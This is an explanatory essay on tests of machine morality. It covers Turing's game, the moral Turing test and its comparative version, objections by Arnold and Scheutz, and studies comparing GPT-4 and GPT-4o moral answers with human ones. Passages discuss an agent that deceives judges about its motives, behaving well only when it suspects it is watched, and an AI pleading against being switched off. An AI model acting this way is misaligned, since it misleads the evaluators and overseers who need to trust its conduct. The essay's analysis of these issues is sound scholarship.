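# Testing whether an artificial agent behaves morally: the moral Turing test, its successors and the objections

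## What a test of machine morality is meant to show

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build and assess machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. People in the field call such a machine an artificial moral agent, meaning a machine whose job includes making moral decisions or acting on them. The term leaves open whether the machine is a moral agent in the sense that an adult human is. Since 2000, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed various tests for these machines. In some, judges compare a machine's moral answers with a human's. In others, researchers mark the answers against a key, probe the reasons behind them, watch what the machine does or inspect its program. The tests' designers disagree about what a machine should have to do to pass and about what passing means.

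### One robot and four conclusions

*Robot Be Good*, a 2010 Scientific American article by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, describes an early machine of this kind. The Andersons had programmed Nao, a humanoid robot, to remind a patient to take medicine. Nao can find the patient, bring the medicine and hold a simple conversation. If the patient refuses, the robot must balance three duties: securing the benefit of the medicine, preventing the harm of a missed dose, and respecting the decision of a competent adult. Reminding the patient too often or notifying the doctor too soon violates the patient's autonomy.

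To balance its duties, the robot uses information entered by an overseer, typically a physician: the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest good the medicine could do, and how long it would take to lose that good. The robot calculates how far each duty is satisfied or violated, and these levels change as the hours pass. It then applies a principle that a learning program derived from cases humans had already judged. The principle says that the robot should challenge the patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. When little is at stake, the robot accepts the refusal. As the balance shifts, it reminds the patient again, and it e-mails the overseer only once the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

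Suppose a patient refuses a pill at ten. At noon and again at two, a robot reminds her to take it. At four, when she is close to serious harm, it emails the doctor, who comes at once. What would show that the robot handled this well?

One way to answer is to look only at what it did. The reminders were reasonable and the e-mail went out in time, so its conduct was acceptable. This is usually called moral performance, which means producing morally acceptable outputs, whatever the cause. A kitchen timer wired to an e-mail account and set for noon, two and four would have shown the same moral performance, because it would have treated this patient in exactly the same way.

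What the timer lacks is moral competence, which means producing acceptable outputs *because of* the morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," as the philosopher Joshua May told the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. A change in the facts exposes the difference. Swap the pill for a vitamin that the patient can safely skip, and the timer still summons the doctor at four. The robot does not, since the stakes enter into its calculation. But now suppose she refuses because the pharmacy has sent the wrong pills. None of the figures the overseer supplies records a patient's reasons, so the robot presses on much as the timer would. It is competent, if that is the word, over a narrow strip of cases. (Nor does competence guarantee a good result every time. If the doctor types in a wrong figure, a perfectly sound weighing of the duties can end in harm.)

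Moral agency is also distinct, and means being able to act for moral reasons and to be answerable for what one does. If the e-mail had gone out too late, the patient's family would have blamed the doctor, the clinic or the programmers. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, observe that an autonomous system that causes harm in ignorance might be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, although its designers might be at fault. So a robot could become very good at judging refusals and still not be something anyone can hold to account. People often behave badly and are still moral agents, which is why we blame a nurse who ignores the patient out of spite. Philosophers and lawyers often add that a moral agent must be sentient and have free will, and no record of reminders and e-mails could by itself settle whether a robot meets those conditions.

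The last conclusion someone might want to draw is that the machine has moral status, meaning that it is owed moral consideration for its own sake. A newborn baby has moral status but no moral agency. Even if the robot handled refused pills faultlessly for ten years, it would remain an open question whether the clinic wronged it by throwing it away.

A test of moral status therefore differs from a test of conduct. In *The Turing Triage Test*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2004) imagines a hospital that has lost most of its power. A senior doctor must first choose which of two patients to keep on life support. Later, the battery of the hospital's diagnostic AI begins to fail, and the AI starts drawing on the power that keeps the surviving patient alive. The doctor must now choose between the patient and the AI, which pleads for its existence and will be permanently destroyed if it is switched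 off. Sparrow proposes that machines will have the moral standing of persons when this second choice is roughly as difficult a dilemma as the first, so that it would sometimes be reasonable to save the machine. If persons are simply beings with certain cognitive capacities, he thinks future machines will pass and eventually outrank us, a result he takes to discredit that account of persons. On the account he prefers, a person is a fitting object of remorse, grief and sympathy, and he argues that machines will fail because we can always doubt that they have the feelings they display. The AI's skill at diagnosis and its treatment of patients do not affect the result, so testing how well a machine responds when a patient refuses a pill does not settle its moral status.

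### Turing's imitation game

Many tests of machine morality derive from a test of machine thinking. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman who are out of sight, reads their typed answers and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version best known today, the interrogator talks to a human and a machine and has to identify the human.

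Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. These figures belong to a forecast about progress and are not fixed parts of the test. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, stresses another point that readers often miss, which is that for Turing doing well in the game is enough for thinking, but a machine that does badly might still think.

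Turing's paper mentions morality only in passing. It lists "tell right from wrong" among the things people say no machine will ever do, alongside falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. Turing replies to the whole list that people generalise from the machines they have met, which were ugly, narrow in purpose and short of storage. This challenges the basis for these doubts but gives no positive reason to think that a machine can tell right from wrong, and Turing proposed no special test for that ability.

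For decades no machine came near to winning the game under serious questioning. That changed with large language models, AI systems that learn to produce language from vast amounts of text and can now often act through software. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 games with 284 participants. In each game, an interrogator had up to five minutes to exchange messages with a human and a machine at once. Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and interrogators took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Without the persona, the same model won 36 per cent of its games. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won only 23 per cent, which suggests that the interrogators were not guessing.

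The persona instructions account for the gap between 36 and 73 per cent, since the underlying model was the same in both conditions. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and the reasons they gave for their verdicts concerned linguistic style more often than knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen describe the game as at its core a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. This description seems right, and it makes the game much narrower than a general measure of mind.

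The game does have one advantage over benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks more commonly used to test AI, because an interrogator can follow up a weak answer. Most benchmarks are narrow and do not change, so a high score may reflect memory of the questions or some shortcut. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

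### Three readings of a pass

Proudfoot distinguishes three reasons interpreters have offered on Turing's behalf for thinking that winning the imitation game matters. Each supports a different conclusion when applied to morality.

On the behaviourist reading, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. The moral counterpart would be that moral agency is nothing more than behaving as moral agents behave. A machine that did so across the whole range of cases would then *be* a moral agent, and there would be no distinction between performance, competence and agency. A behaviourist can still exclude the kitchen timer, because it fails as soon as anyone varies the case. A harder example is an imaginary machine that passes the test by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation. It would behave impeccably and, most people feel, understand nothing. Defenders of the test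 answer that no such machine could exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports a calculation that a table covering just fifty exchanges would need a number of entries more than 22,000 digits long. This answer supports using the test on real machines, but not the claim that thinking *is* the behaviour, because a definition has to hold for imaginary machines too. Turing himself seems not to have wanted a definition. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes a 1952 BBC broadcast in which he declined to define thinking and said he could add little except that it was a sort of buzzing in his head.

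The inductive reading, which the philosopher James Moor defends, treats success in the game as evidence of thinking, though later discoveries can overturn that evidence. For example, we would withdraw the inference if we learned that a person had been operating the machine by remote control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence is stronger when the games are longer, the interrogators and other players are more skilled, and there are more independent runs, so one short success against novices is rather weak evidence.

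Applied to morality, the inductive reading most readily supports a conclusion about conduct. If a robot has responded acceptably to many refusals by patients, of kinds its programmers did not foresee, we have grounds to expect acceptable conduct with the next patient. The record can also support a conclusion about competence if the robot's responsiveness to the relevant considerations explains it better than the alternatives do. For a large language model, prior exposure is always a possible alternative explanation because, as the UAB Reporter points out, these models have already encountered the moral test questions that experts wrote for humans, along with the commentary on them. A conclusion about agency is harder to support. We know that good moral behaviour goes together with answerability in human adults, but whether the same connection holds for machines is the point in dispute, and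 evidence from one kind of creature does not settle it.

Proudfoot favours the response-dependence reading. Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and held that whether a machine thinks depends as much on us as on the machine. This is roughly like the view that to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal light. On this reading, a machine thinks if interrogators respond to it as a thinking thing under the conditions of the game. That would explain the game's odd design, since the experiment would be about the interrogator.

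A response-dependence view of morality would bear most directly on agency. A machine would count as a moral agent if people, under suitable conditions, responded to it as one, for instance by trusting it, resenting it or demanding that it explain itself. This has some plausibility, because the idea of an agent is closely tied to praise and blame. But it would not tell us whether the machine behaves well. A patient who suffers from a missed dose suffers just as much if a panel found the robot conscientious. And if a few lines of instruction about slang can double the rate at which interrogators take a model for human, a defender of the view has to specify the suitable conditions very carefully before people's responses can settle a question as serious as who is answerable.

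The inductive reading looks the most useful of the three for testing actual machines. It lets the tester treat evidence as stronger or weaker, and it requires the tester to state what that evidence is meant to support.

### Machines that act "as if"

Early machine ethicists had a practical reason to start work before philosophers had settled these questions. When Allen and colleagues wrote in 2006, driverless trains were already common at airports, and software was already making decisions that affected people's lives. Colin Allen had driven from Texas to California, and when he tried to buy fuel near the coast, a central computer flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home as suspicious and blocked his card. Allen and colleagues asked how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation. Hundreds of engineers may work on the parts of such a system,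 and often none of them can predict what the whole will do in a new situation. The system can harm people even if it is not to blame. Allen and colleagues therefore wanted machines that could assess for themselves whether an option was ethically acceptable.

They deferred the question of whether such a machine would be a genuine moral agent. They disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind at all, but agreed that engineers could work on acceptable behaviour whatever the answer. They set the field the task of getting machines to "act as if they were moral agents".

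For the robot with the pill, this means aiming at acceptable conduct without claiming, at least for now, that the robot has agency. The implications for competence are less clear. Allen and colleagues also wrote that a system meant to minimise harm must be aware of possible harmful consequences and select its actions accordingly. The timer does neither, so even an "as if" agent needs some sensitivity to the considerations that matter.

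They left open whether emotions, a sense of self or consciousness might be essential to good moral decisions, and thought that only trying to build the machines would show how far one could get without these. If a robot needed something like feeling to tell a frightened patient from a stubborn one, the question they had deferred would become an engineering problem. The Andersons were more hopeful. In their Scientific American article, they suggested that a machine might perceive human emotions and include them in its calculations without having any of its own, and added that emotion often leads people to behave unethically.

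Engineers who build machines to act as if they were moral need a way to tell when they have succeeded, but Allen and colleagues warned that moral behaviour has no clear task specification. They called on the field to develop criteria and tests for a machine's moral aptitude. They described one such test, the moral Turing test, which adapts Turing's game. A machine passes when judges cannot tell its moral answers or actions from a human's.

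## The moral Turing test and the objection to imitation

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the moral Turing test in 2000, in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*. They hoped it would let people assess machines without first agreeing on an ethical theory. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Kantians hold that some duties bind us whatever the consequences, and that the principle a person acts on matters. If a competent patient refuses her pill, a utilitarian will want to know how much good the pill would do, while a Kantian may think her refusal settles the matter. Designers cannot wait for this dispute to end before testing a robot. Turing had faced a similar problem with the word "thinking", and he replaced the definition with a game.

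### Conversations and descriptions of actions

In the first version of the moral Turing test, an interrogator questions a human and a machine as in Turing's game, but only about morality. If interrogators cannot identify the machine more accurately than by guessing, it passes and is, "on this criterion", a moral agent. Six years later, Allen made the weaker claim that a machine could act "as if" it were a moral agent.

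This version avoids ethical theory, because an interrogator trying to spot the machine needs some idea of what people say about morality but no view about which of them are right. For the same reason, passing doesn't depend on the quality of the answers. A machine that convincingly reproduced the opinions of a human bigot or cheat would pass.

A finding that an interrogator did "no better than guessing" means little unless we know how many comparisons she made. Suppose she judges twenty pairs. By the usual statistical convention, she has beaten chance only if guessing would do as well less than one time in twenty, which here means getting at least fifteen right. An interrogator who can spot the machine 70 per cent of the time still has about a 58 per cent chance of getting fewer than fifteen right. A machine that can be detected this often would therefore probably pass a test with twenty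 pairs, but would almost certainly fail one with two hundred.

Conversation also favours articulate agents, though a nurse who explains herself badly may treat her patients very well. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore described a second version that focuses on action. The interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of actual, morally significant actions by a human and a machine, with all identifying references removed. The machine fails if the interrogator identifies it more often than chance would predict.

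For the medicine robot, one description might say that the carer reminded the patient at noon and at two and called the doctor at four. The other would say how a nurse handled a similar refusal. Clues to which agent is human are hard to remove because some of them are morally relevant. If the nurse forgot the second reminder at the end of a double shift, the judge needs to know about the shift to decide how harshly to judge her, but mentioning it reveals that she is human.

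Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that both versions examine talk, when morality is mainly about what an agent does. They distinguish attributing a moral predicate, as when someone calls a lie wrong, from performing the act the predicate applies to. One of their examples is a writer at a laptop who can correctly say that it was good of one person to help another, but who may never help anyone. They are right about the conversational version. If I tell a machine about a man's lies and ask whether he did wrong, I learn whether it can classify lies but not whether it tells them.

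Thomas and Hussain's objection is much weaker against the second version of the test. They conclude that the interrogator gives the participants descriptions of actions and asks the machine to judge them. But in the second version, as they explain earlier in the paper, the interrogator reads and judges the descriptions, and the machine performs the actions. A robot that spoke beautifully about patients' welfare but left them without their medicine would be judged only on its actions.

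The remaining worry is about evidence. Thomas and Hussain point out that a description cannot guarantee that the agent performed the action. The description may also be selective, or written by someone with a product to sell. This is a reason to insist on good records and a fair choice of episodes, as a hospital inquiry would. Their objection is strongest against experiments that use the name "moral Turing test" but collect only written opinions from machines.

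### Asking which agent is less moral

Allen, Varner and Zinser saw a different flaw in the second version. A machine might be recognisable, and so fail the test, because it consistently acts better than a human would in the same situation. Something like this may have happened in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), where people could pick out a language model's moral evaluations, possibly because they found them superior.

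The three therefore proposed the comparative moral Turing test, or cMTT, in which the judge reads the pair and is asked instead whether one agent is less moral than the other. The machine passes if judges pick it as less moral no more often than they pick the human. If judges pick the machine in 30 of a hundred pairs, the human in 45 and neither in 25, the machine passes, even if every judge could easily tell which agent was the machine.

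This rule counts cases but ignores how serious they are. A robot could be slightly more patient than the nurses in ninety-five refusals out of a hundred, leave the patient to die in the other five, and still pass. A stricter rule would fail the machine if it came out worse in any single pair. *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test* (Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, 2015) goes further and describes the aim as finding out which agent is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of situations. But under a rule that strict, one eccentric judge could fail an excellent machine. Weighting the cases by seriousness would be more sensible, but someone would then have to decide how serious each one is, which is an ethical question.

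The new question brings ethics back into the test, because a judge who has to say which agent is less moral must apply her own standard. One judge thinks it was responsible to call the doctor at four, and another thinks it overrode a competent adult. The cMTT gets around their disagreement only by counting votes. The designers no longer need to agree on a theory, but the result may depend on who sits on the panel, which was much less of a problem in the original version.

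The test's inventors also thought that ordinary human conduct might be too low a standard. People lose their tempers, cut corners and tell convenient lies, and we tolerate much of this from one another. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm agree that it is reasonable to demand more of robots for the sake of safety. They would like a robot to be reliable and, unlike a person, not to be distracted by irrelevant observations when deciding what to do.

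The standard depends on which human the tester chooses. Almost any working robot would pass if compared with a nurse who ignores patients out of spite. Allen, Varner and Zinser wrote of designing "a morally praiseworthy agent", but an agent that is merely no worse than that nurse doesn't deserve much praise. The tester could instead choose the best nurse on the ward, but would need a view about good nursing before the test began to identify that nurse.

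### Arnold and Scheutz's objection

In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argue that the whole approach rests on a mistake. They grant that its inventors introduced the idea carefully and with cautions. Their complaint is that it lingered as a touchstone for people building moral reasoning into machines, although nobody had worked out such a test in detail. They locate the mistake in imitation, and they think it remains even when the test concerns actions for which an agent is morally accountable. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

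1. A machine passes the moral Turing test if judges cannot tell its answers or actions from a human's.
2. A machine can achieve this by deceiving the judges.
3. A machine can achieve this even though its reasoning is inadequate.
4. A machine can achieve this while behaving less well than it is able to, because it only has to match a human, failings included.
5. So a pass does not show that a machine reasons or behaves as an autonomous system should.

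Against the original version the argument succeeds: the first premise is simply the pass condition, and the others are easy to illustrate.

 

Turing's game requires the machine to deceive the interrogator by pretending to be a person. Current language models can do this, as Jones and Bergen found in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Keeping up the pretence takes some intelligence, so it does little harm in a test of intelligence. But requiring it is perverse in a test of morality, because a machine fails if it answers honestly when the interrogator asks "Are you human?"

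The comparative version (cMTT) avoids this absurdity. Premise 1 is false of it, because a machine can announce that it is a machine and still pass. But the cMTT is less secure against an agent that deceives people about its motives.

Two carers might each find a roll of banknotes under a patient's mattress and leave it there. The first leaves it because it belongs to the patient. The second knows what people expect of a carer, cares only about looking good, and suspects that the family has installed a camera. Descriptions of what they did would be identical, so judges would see no difference. To tell the carers apart, the tester needs episodes in which the second carer believed that nobody would ever find out. The action-based test can include such episodes if someone has recorded them without the carer's knowledge. The conversational test can't, because the candidate gives every answer to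 the person it wants to impress.

Secret recording can miss the faults of an agent built to win approval. Where the judges are wrong about what is right, the agent will act wrongly and they will approve. If judges tend to be charmed by a warm, apologetic manner and pay too little attention to whether the patient had a good reason to refuse the pill, a machine built to please them will be warm and apologetic while pressing her to take it. The cMTT measures the judges' opinion, so the score would reflect this fault only if the judges knew more than the machine predicted or thought harder than usual.

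The comparative version does not repair premise 3, and judging actions instead of conversation makes the problem worse. An interrogator can ask the machine why it called the doctor and follow up on a weak answer. A judge who reads only that the call was made at four cannot tell whether a robot weighed the risk of harm or a timer was set for four. Varying the cases helps, because poor reasoning tends to produce a poor action eventually, but the cases that matter most may be rare ones that no tester has thought of.

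Premise 4 needs amending. In the comparative version, a machine no longer loses by being better than people, so it has no reason to copy their failings. But it gains nothing by being *much* better, so a system capable of excellent conduct can pass by behaving only as well as a human. The remedy is to raise the pass mark, for instance by requiring judges to pick the human as less moral in most pairs. This works as long as judges recognise better conduct when they read about it. If a robot calls the doctor early because of a danger the judges do not understand, they may judge it less moral because it seems officious.

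The comparative test therefore largely fixes one fault of the original, its reliance on imitation in the strict sense. But both tests still rely on how an agent's behaviour looks to a judge. Arnold and Scheutz would rather have designers verify how a system reaches its decisions.

### Judging by behaviour alone

Some critics would object even to a machine that behaved well whether or not anyone was watching. They say that *simulated* ethics is fake ethics, like an actor playing a saint. *Black Box Deployed* (2025), a paper on moral criteria for large language models, answers this charge of "moral fakery". It uses the phrase "simulating moral agency" to avoid claiming that the systems have moral agency. One of its replies is that the critics idealise human beings, whose moral reasoning is often emotional and made up after the event. Another is that what matters to anyone deploying a system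 is whether its actions are consistently acceptable.

The first reply is fair, because if people often invent their reasons afterwards, it would be odd to fail a machine for doing the same. But that does not make invented reasons any more useful for predicting what the machine will do next. The second reply depends heavily on the word "consistently", which covers future cases too. A tester who has seen only past actions must assume that whatever produced them will keep producing similar ones. So it matters a great deal whether the machine was responding to the patient's interests or to the presence of an inspector, even to a tester who does not care whether it has a true moral compass.

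Gerdes and Øhrstrøm note that utilitarians can be content with good behaviour, because they judge actions by their consequences. Most moral philosophers also care about the agent's inner states. Aristotle distinguished being good from merely acting well, and Kant thought that a good action had to come from a sense of duty. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also cite John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that a machine could converse perfectly by manipulating symbols that mean nothing to it.

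They then borrow James Moor's classification of machines. An ethical impact agent has moral effects, like the robot jockeys in Qatar that replace young boys in dangerous camel races. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards built in, like a cash machine that blocks suspicious transactions. An explicit ethical agent can reason about ethics within a limited domain, and a full ethical agent has consciousness, intentions and free will, as people do. Moor advised the field to focus on explicit ethical agents because machines with mental states were purely speculative.

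Gerdes and Øhrstrøm grant that inner states may matter, but argue that we have access only to performance, in humans as much as in robots. We call a woman generous because of what she does, and they ask why we should demand more of a robot. On this view, the moral Turing test shares its lack of access to inner states with every moral assessment of other people.

The comparison with people is a good one, but it proves less than it seems to. The example is a woman who is generous "because she acts out of generosity", and acting *out of* generosity means having a certain motive. We infer that motive from her behaviour and from our knowledge of what usually motivates people, including ourselves. That knowledge may mislead us about a machine. However, a machine's designers can sometimes examine its workings in ways that nobody can examine a person's, so performance is not necessarily the only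 evidence we could have. The lack of access to inner states therefore does not invalidate behavioural tests, but it limits how far a tester can generalise from a pass.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm call a pass only an early step, and they distinguish the reasoning a machine needs to pass from real ethical decision-making. Following the computer scientist Drew McDermott, they say that a genuine ethical decision involves a conflict between ethics and self-interest, and that the agent must be free to choose the selfish option. A robot can pass without this freedom, as long as it can represent what it is to act freely.

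### A test that is enough but not required

Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, asks whether an artificial intelligence can act morally, and defends a behavioural moral Turing test as a good *sufficiency* test. Passing is enough for us to count a machine as acting morally, but failing does not show that it acts otherwise. This answers the worry about machines that would fail the original test because they stand out by being too good, since on Bohn's understanding that failure would not count against them.

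A sufficiency test must not pass the wrong agents, and Arnold and Scheutz's second and third premises are strongest on this point. A single possible machine that passed without acting morally would refute the claim that passing is sufficient. The carer who wants only to look good is an obvious candidate for a counterexample. A defender could say that a long and varied enough test would expose her, or that she does act morally, whatever her motives. The second reply has some plausibility, since leaving the money alone was the right thing to do. But "acting morally" can also mean doing the right thing for the right reason, and behaviour is much less likely to be sufficient for that.

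Diane Proudfoot replied to Bohn in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024), and Bohn answered in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). Bohn's test has the same logical form as Turing's game. But on the response-dependence reading that Proudfoot favours in her encyclopedia article, Turing's game is not a behavioural criterion, so a behavioural moral test can take little from it beyond that form, and defenders of the moral test still have to say which behaviour is enough.

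### A robot that calculates correctly

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think engineers could build a machine that passes the moral Turing test within a limited domain, and they sketch how, using the work of the logician Arthur Prior. Prior held that if we could ever have a complete description of a situation and all the relevant moral rules, we could infer our true obligation from them automatically.

The sketch begins with an agent that can now bring about one of two situations tomorrow, described by the propositions *s₁* and *s₂*. In the case of the refused pill, *s₁* might be that the patient has seen the doctor and *s₂* that she has not. If F(1) means "tomorrow it will be the case that", M means "it is possible that" and N means "it is necessary that", then MF(1)*s₁* and MF(1)*s₂* are both true, while NF(1)*s₁* and NF(1)*s₂* are both false. These formulas describe an open future, which is how a machine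 that lacks free choice can represent having it.

The next step is to add an operator O for "it is obligatory that" and to decide how it relates to the others. One candidate principle, associated with Kant, is that if it is obligatory that *p* will be the case, then it is possible that *p* will be the case, or OF(*x*)*p* → MF(*x*)*p*, where *x* is a length of time. Under this principle, the robot cannot have a duty to get the patient to a doctor if no doctor can be reached. Another, named after the logician Jaakko Hintikka, is that whatever is impossible is forbidden, or ¬MF(*x*)*p* → O¬F(*x*)*p*. This claim is stronger and rather odd, since it makes getting the patient to a doctor wrong, and not merely futile, when no doctor can be reached. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm leave open which of these principles to accept.

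The logic does not itself say which future is better. For that the robot needs the description and the rules, and neither will ever be complete. Prior also denied that one could define obligation by the best total consequences, because what happens later depends on the choices of other free agents. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm therefore expect that any such system will meet cases outside its intended context in which it fails the moral Turing test. The medicine robot, which has no way to record that the pharmacy sent the wrong pills, is already an example. A pass on refused medicines is a pass on refused medicines, and a tester who wants to say more must test more widely. (Large language models do not depend on hand-written rules of this kind, so the range of cases they can address is far wider, but a tester still sees only a sample of it.)

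Even if a robot passes the comparative test by calculating better than people can, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm doubt that we would always be glad of it. They take their example from the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which Detective Spooner is trying to save a twelve-year-old girl from drowning when a robot pulls him out instead. The robot has calculated that he is more likely to survive, and the girl dies. Its choice is easy to defend because it saves the person it has the better chance of saving and allows the girl's death as a side effect, without using her death as a means. But Spooner is sure that a human would have tried to save the girl.

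Gerdes and Øhrstrøm explain why he might have a point by turning to the Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup, who held that ethics grows out of our dependence on one another. When someone's life is in my hands, she needs me to respond to *her*, and even a sound calculation can get in the way of that. They conclude that every formal system of ethics will sometimes have consequences that people are right to reject, so a machine may outperform humans in a limited practical sense but never in general.

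Their argument does not support so strong a conclusion. An incomplete set of rules will sometimes go wrong, but people's moral understanding is incomplete too, as Gerdes and Øhrstrøm acknowledge when they say that this limitation may not disqualify a machine from passing. It is also not obvious that Spooner is right. A rescuer who goes for the child against the odds may be responding to something the robot missed, or may lose both people instead of one.

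The case is still awkward for the moral Turing test. In the original version, judges who share Spooner's view of human nature would spot the machine at once, and it would fail whether or not it had chosen well. In the comparative version, the result would depend on how many judges would have wanted the robot to save the girl.

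## Blind comparisons of human and machine moral judgements

In 2024, Aharoni and colleagues published a trial of both the moral Turing test and its comparative version, the first with a large language model. As far as they knew, nobody had systematically tried either test for more than twenty years. Judges read pairs of short moral evaluations, one written by a person and one by GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model. They first said which evaluation in each pair was better, without knowing that a machine had written any of them, and then tried to identify the machine's.

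### Ten pairs of answers

Aharoni and colleagues used ten descriptions of misbehaviour. Five were serious wrongs, such as shooting a dog, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong, and trained raters picked out the best answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same request but kept its first answer about each act, so only the students' answers were selected for quality.

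In one scenario, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student wrote that the man had hurt an innocent person whether or not he fired, and had robbed someone hard-working to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had used force and intimidation to threaten a life, which violated the victim's right to safety and autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would prolong a cycle of addiction and harm. Both answers condemn the act, so a judge who prefers one must be responding to its reasons or wording.

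The final sample was 286 US adults, although the abstract gives 299. Judges answered ten questions about each pair, such as which author was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more, and could say they had no preference. Each question was scored separately across the ten pairs. A judge scored −1 each time they favoured the machine, +1 each time they favoured the human and 0 when they had no preference, so totals could range from −10 to +10.

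The median score across all ten questions was −1.40, with negative scores favouring GPT-4. Aharoni and colleagues call the effect large, but their statistic reflects how consistently judges leaned towards GPT-4 more than how far they leaned. GPT-4's lead was widest for intelligence, with a median of −3, and narrower for virtue, fairness and trustworthiness, at −1 each. There was no difference on compassion.

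Up to this point, only seven judges had suspected that any of the writers was not human. The researchers then told the judges that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Between 58 per cent (for a case of arson) and 82 per cent (for trying on a shirt in a shop) of the identifications were correct, and the typical judge got seven pairs out of ten right.

The same answers therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, in which any difference counts against the machine, even if judges prefer the machine's answers. A judge may find talk of rights and autonomy more impressive than talk of hurting people, but also more like what a computer would say.

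The results offer little support for Aharoni and colleagues' suggestion that judges may have recognised GPT-4's answers because they were better. If quality had been the clue, judges should have identified the machine more often where they preferred its answers more strongly. Their preference was stronger for serious wrongs, but they identified the machine slightly more often for breaches of convention (73 per cent against 70). When asked how the two kinds of answer differed, judges most often mentioned word choice and length.

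Ten answers are also a small sample of what GPT-4 can write. The 286 judges are enough to estimate fairly precisely how Americans respond to these ten pairs, but the results are a much rougher guide to how the same people would respond to another ten.

### A professional ethicist as the opponent

Undergraduates writing a few sentences for a researcher set a low standard for comparison. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) also compared a model with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes their two experiments. In one, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of other participants. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and GPT-4o,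 a later model, scored higher than Appiah on every measure except nuance, where the two did not differ significantly. Judges in both experiments often recognised the machine's text, so the models' answers again did well on the comparative test and badly on the original.

GPT-4o may have had an unfair advantage. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that some of the columns could have been in its training data. For their own comparison, they used twenty dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in his style.

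The judges in Meincke and colleagues' study were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded. Some judges saw one piece of advice at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. Their ratings of GPT-4's advice and Appiah's did not differ significantly. Others saw both pieces and chose GPT-4's as the more useful 57 per cent of the time. The online recruits favoured it in 59.6 per cent of choices, the academics and clergy in 55.5 per cent and the business students in 51.3 per cent.

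Only the first of those three figures differs reliably from an even split. Meincke and colleagues conclude that experts judged the two sources equally valuable, but just eleven experts made the direct choice. Their answers are compatible with an underlying rate of preference for GPT-4 between about one third and three quarters. A safer conclusion is that this panel showed no sign of a strong preference for Appiah. The question was also about usefulness, and more useful advice is not necessarily morally better.

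A machine can win such comparisons without being recognisable as a machine. Meincke and colleagues cite an experiment by Howe and colleagues (2023) in which people could not tell ChatGPT's advice from that of professional columnists, and viewed ChatGPT's more favourably.

### What else a preference can measure

A judge may prefer an answer because it is longer, is better written, or agrees with her. None of the experiments rules out all of these explanations.

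Aharoni and colleagues controlled length only loosely. They told GPT-4 to stay under 600 characters, and its answers averaged 405, compared with 324 for the students'. They corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and removed phrases such as "In my opinion", which began almost every GPT-4 answer, but they didn't change GPT-4's word choice or formality. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the ratings to style. In Dillion's comparison, according to The Decoder, GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead but not all of it. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports a study by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao in which trust in a chatbot depended partly on how well its manner fitted the severity of the situation.

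*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) is the most direct attempt to remove differences of style. The study used sixty dilemmas familiar from moral psychology. Some were "personal", such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Others were "impersonal", such as whether to divert the trolley towards one person, and some had no moral content. Thirty people answered each dilemma, and the researchers also collected thirty answers from each of two models in the GPT-3.5 family. A separate group of 230 people read these answers one at a time, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each, and said whether they agreed with it.

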